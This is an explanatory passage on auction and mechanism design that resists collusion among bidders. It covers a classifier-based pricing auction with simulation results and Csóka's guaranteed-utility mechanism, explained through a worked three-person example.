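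### Predicting who is colluding

Kudva and colleagues design an auction that sells identical items to bidders who want one each. The seller predicts who is colluding, using a classifier trained on past auctions. The seller then sets one price using only the bids of predicted non-colluders, and offers those bidders the items first. The predicted colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price.

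The seller must set this price without letting any winner influence it. Suppose there are two items and the predicted non-colluders bid 9, 7, 5 and 2. The seller first looks only at the bids of 2 and 5, and considers prices of 5 or more. If it expects a higher price to give a better result, it can also look at the bid of 7, but must then charge at least 7. A bidder whose bid the seller has looked at can't win, so nobody can win an item more cheaply by changing their bid.

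If every prediction is correct, honest bidding is best for everyone, including the colluders, because they can't affect the price or how many items are left for them. Overbidding could only win them items that none of them thinks are worth the price. This argument treats all the colluders as one coalition that can pass items among its members. Rival coalitions competing for the leftover items could still try to crowd each other out.

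Colluders whom the classifier misses can lower their bids to bring down the price. Honest bidders wrongly flagged as colluders have to wait for leftovers and compete with colluders who overbid. Kudva and colleagues' lower bound on the auction's expected value falls as more honest bidders are flagged, so they recommend a classifier that errs toward missing colluders rather than flagging honest bidders.

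Even when the classifier makes mistakes, honest bidders still do best by bidding honestly. If there are r items and the classifier correctly identifies at least r + 1 honest bidders, the price is also never below the (r + 1)th highest of their bids. For example, if there are two items and the correctly identified honest bidders bid 9, 7 and 5, the price is at least 5.

Kudva and colleagues also tested this auction in the simulations that showed how far collusion cuts Vickrey revenue. They varied the share of colluders from 10% to 90% and measured total value, revenue and the value that honest bidders received, each as a share of its level in a Vickrey auction without collusion. The table shows the worst result on any of these measures at any level of collusion:

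| Auction | Uniform values | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price with random rationing | 24% | 38% |
| Vickrey | 49% | 39% |
| Classifier-based price, with labels from a coin flip | 80% | 57% |

Even when the classifier gives no information about who is colluding, as in the last row, the auction has a better worst case than the other two. With perfect predictions, revenue was at least 93% of its collusion-free level with uniform values and at least 80% with exponential values.

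But a poor classifier can leave honest bidders worse off than in either of the other auctions. This happened when most bidders colluded, values were exponentially distributed, and the classifier labelled bidders at random in proportion to the true share of colluders. The seller in these simulations also knew the distribution of the bidders' values, which a real seller would have to estimate.

### Guaranteeing the outsiders' payoffs

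A mechanism can remove a coalition's incentive to misreport, without knowing who is in it, by guaranteeing every honest participant's expected payoff. Suppose three participants can expect a total payoff of at most 9, and each one who reports honestly is guaranteed an expected payoff of 3 whatever the others report. If two of them collude, the third still expects 3, so the pair can expect at most 6, which they could already expect by reporting honestly. Csóka describes such a guaranteed-utility mechanism, which also chooses the most valuable outcome.

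In Csóka's example, three people each value a project at −6 or 10, with equal probability. The project goes ahead if at least two people value it at 10. If everyone is honest, each person expects 3 before learning their own value.

The mechanism considers the reports one at a time. Whenever a report changes what another person can expect, that person pays the reporter for the improvement or receives compensation for the loss. Suppose the reports are −6, −6 and 10:

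1. Person 1's report of −6 makes the project less likely. The other two can now expect only 2.50 each instead of 3, so person 1 pays each of them 0.50.
2. Person 2's report of −6 rules the project out. This raises person 1's expected payoff from −1.50 to 0, so person 1 pays person 2 1.50. It lowers person 3's from 2.50 to 0, so person 2 pays person 3 2.50.
3. Person 3's report of 10 changes nothing for the others, so nobody pays.

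Overall, person 1 pays 2.50, person 2 pays 0.50 and person 3 receives 3. The payments always add up to zero.

Averaging the payments over every order in which the mechanism could consider the reports gives an honest person these payoffs:

| The other two reports | Payoff if own value is −6 | Payoff if own value is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| −6 and 10 | −3 | 9 | 3 |
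| −6 and −6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

It matters who pays for each change. An older mechanism called AGV also rewards people for the expected effect of their reports on others, but splits the cost of each person's reward equally among the others. If persons 1 and 2 value the project at −6 and 10 but both report 10, their joint payoff under AGV rises from 1 to 6 if person 3 reports −6, and from 3 to 4 if person 3 reports 10.

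Green and Laffont's theorem doesn't rule out the guaranteed-utility mechanism, because the theorem applies only to mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the others report. Under the guaranteed-utility mechanism, honesty is best for a coalition only on average, and only if the outsiders are honest.

The guarantee also applies only before people learn their own values. Someone who already knows they value the project at −6 can expect a payoff of zero at best, and might refuse to take part.

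The mechanism requires the correct probabilities for each person's possible values, and one person's value must be independent of the others'. Suppose it uses equal probabilities for person 3 valuing the project at −6 or 10, but the true probability of 10 is three-quarters. Person 3 expects 6.50 if the others both report 10, but only 4.50 if they both report −6. Other people's reports can now change what person 3 expects, so the argument that person 3 is protected from a coalition no longer works.

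Csóka also describes a version for tenders that doesn't need these probabilities. But for an ordinary auction of several items, this version is just the pay-as-bid auction, where bidders can still profit by acting as a consortium.
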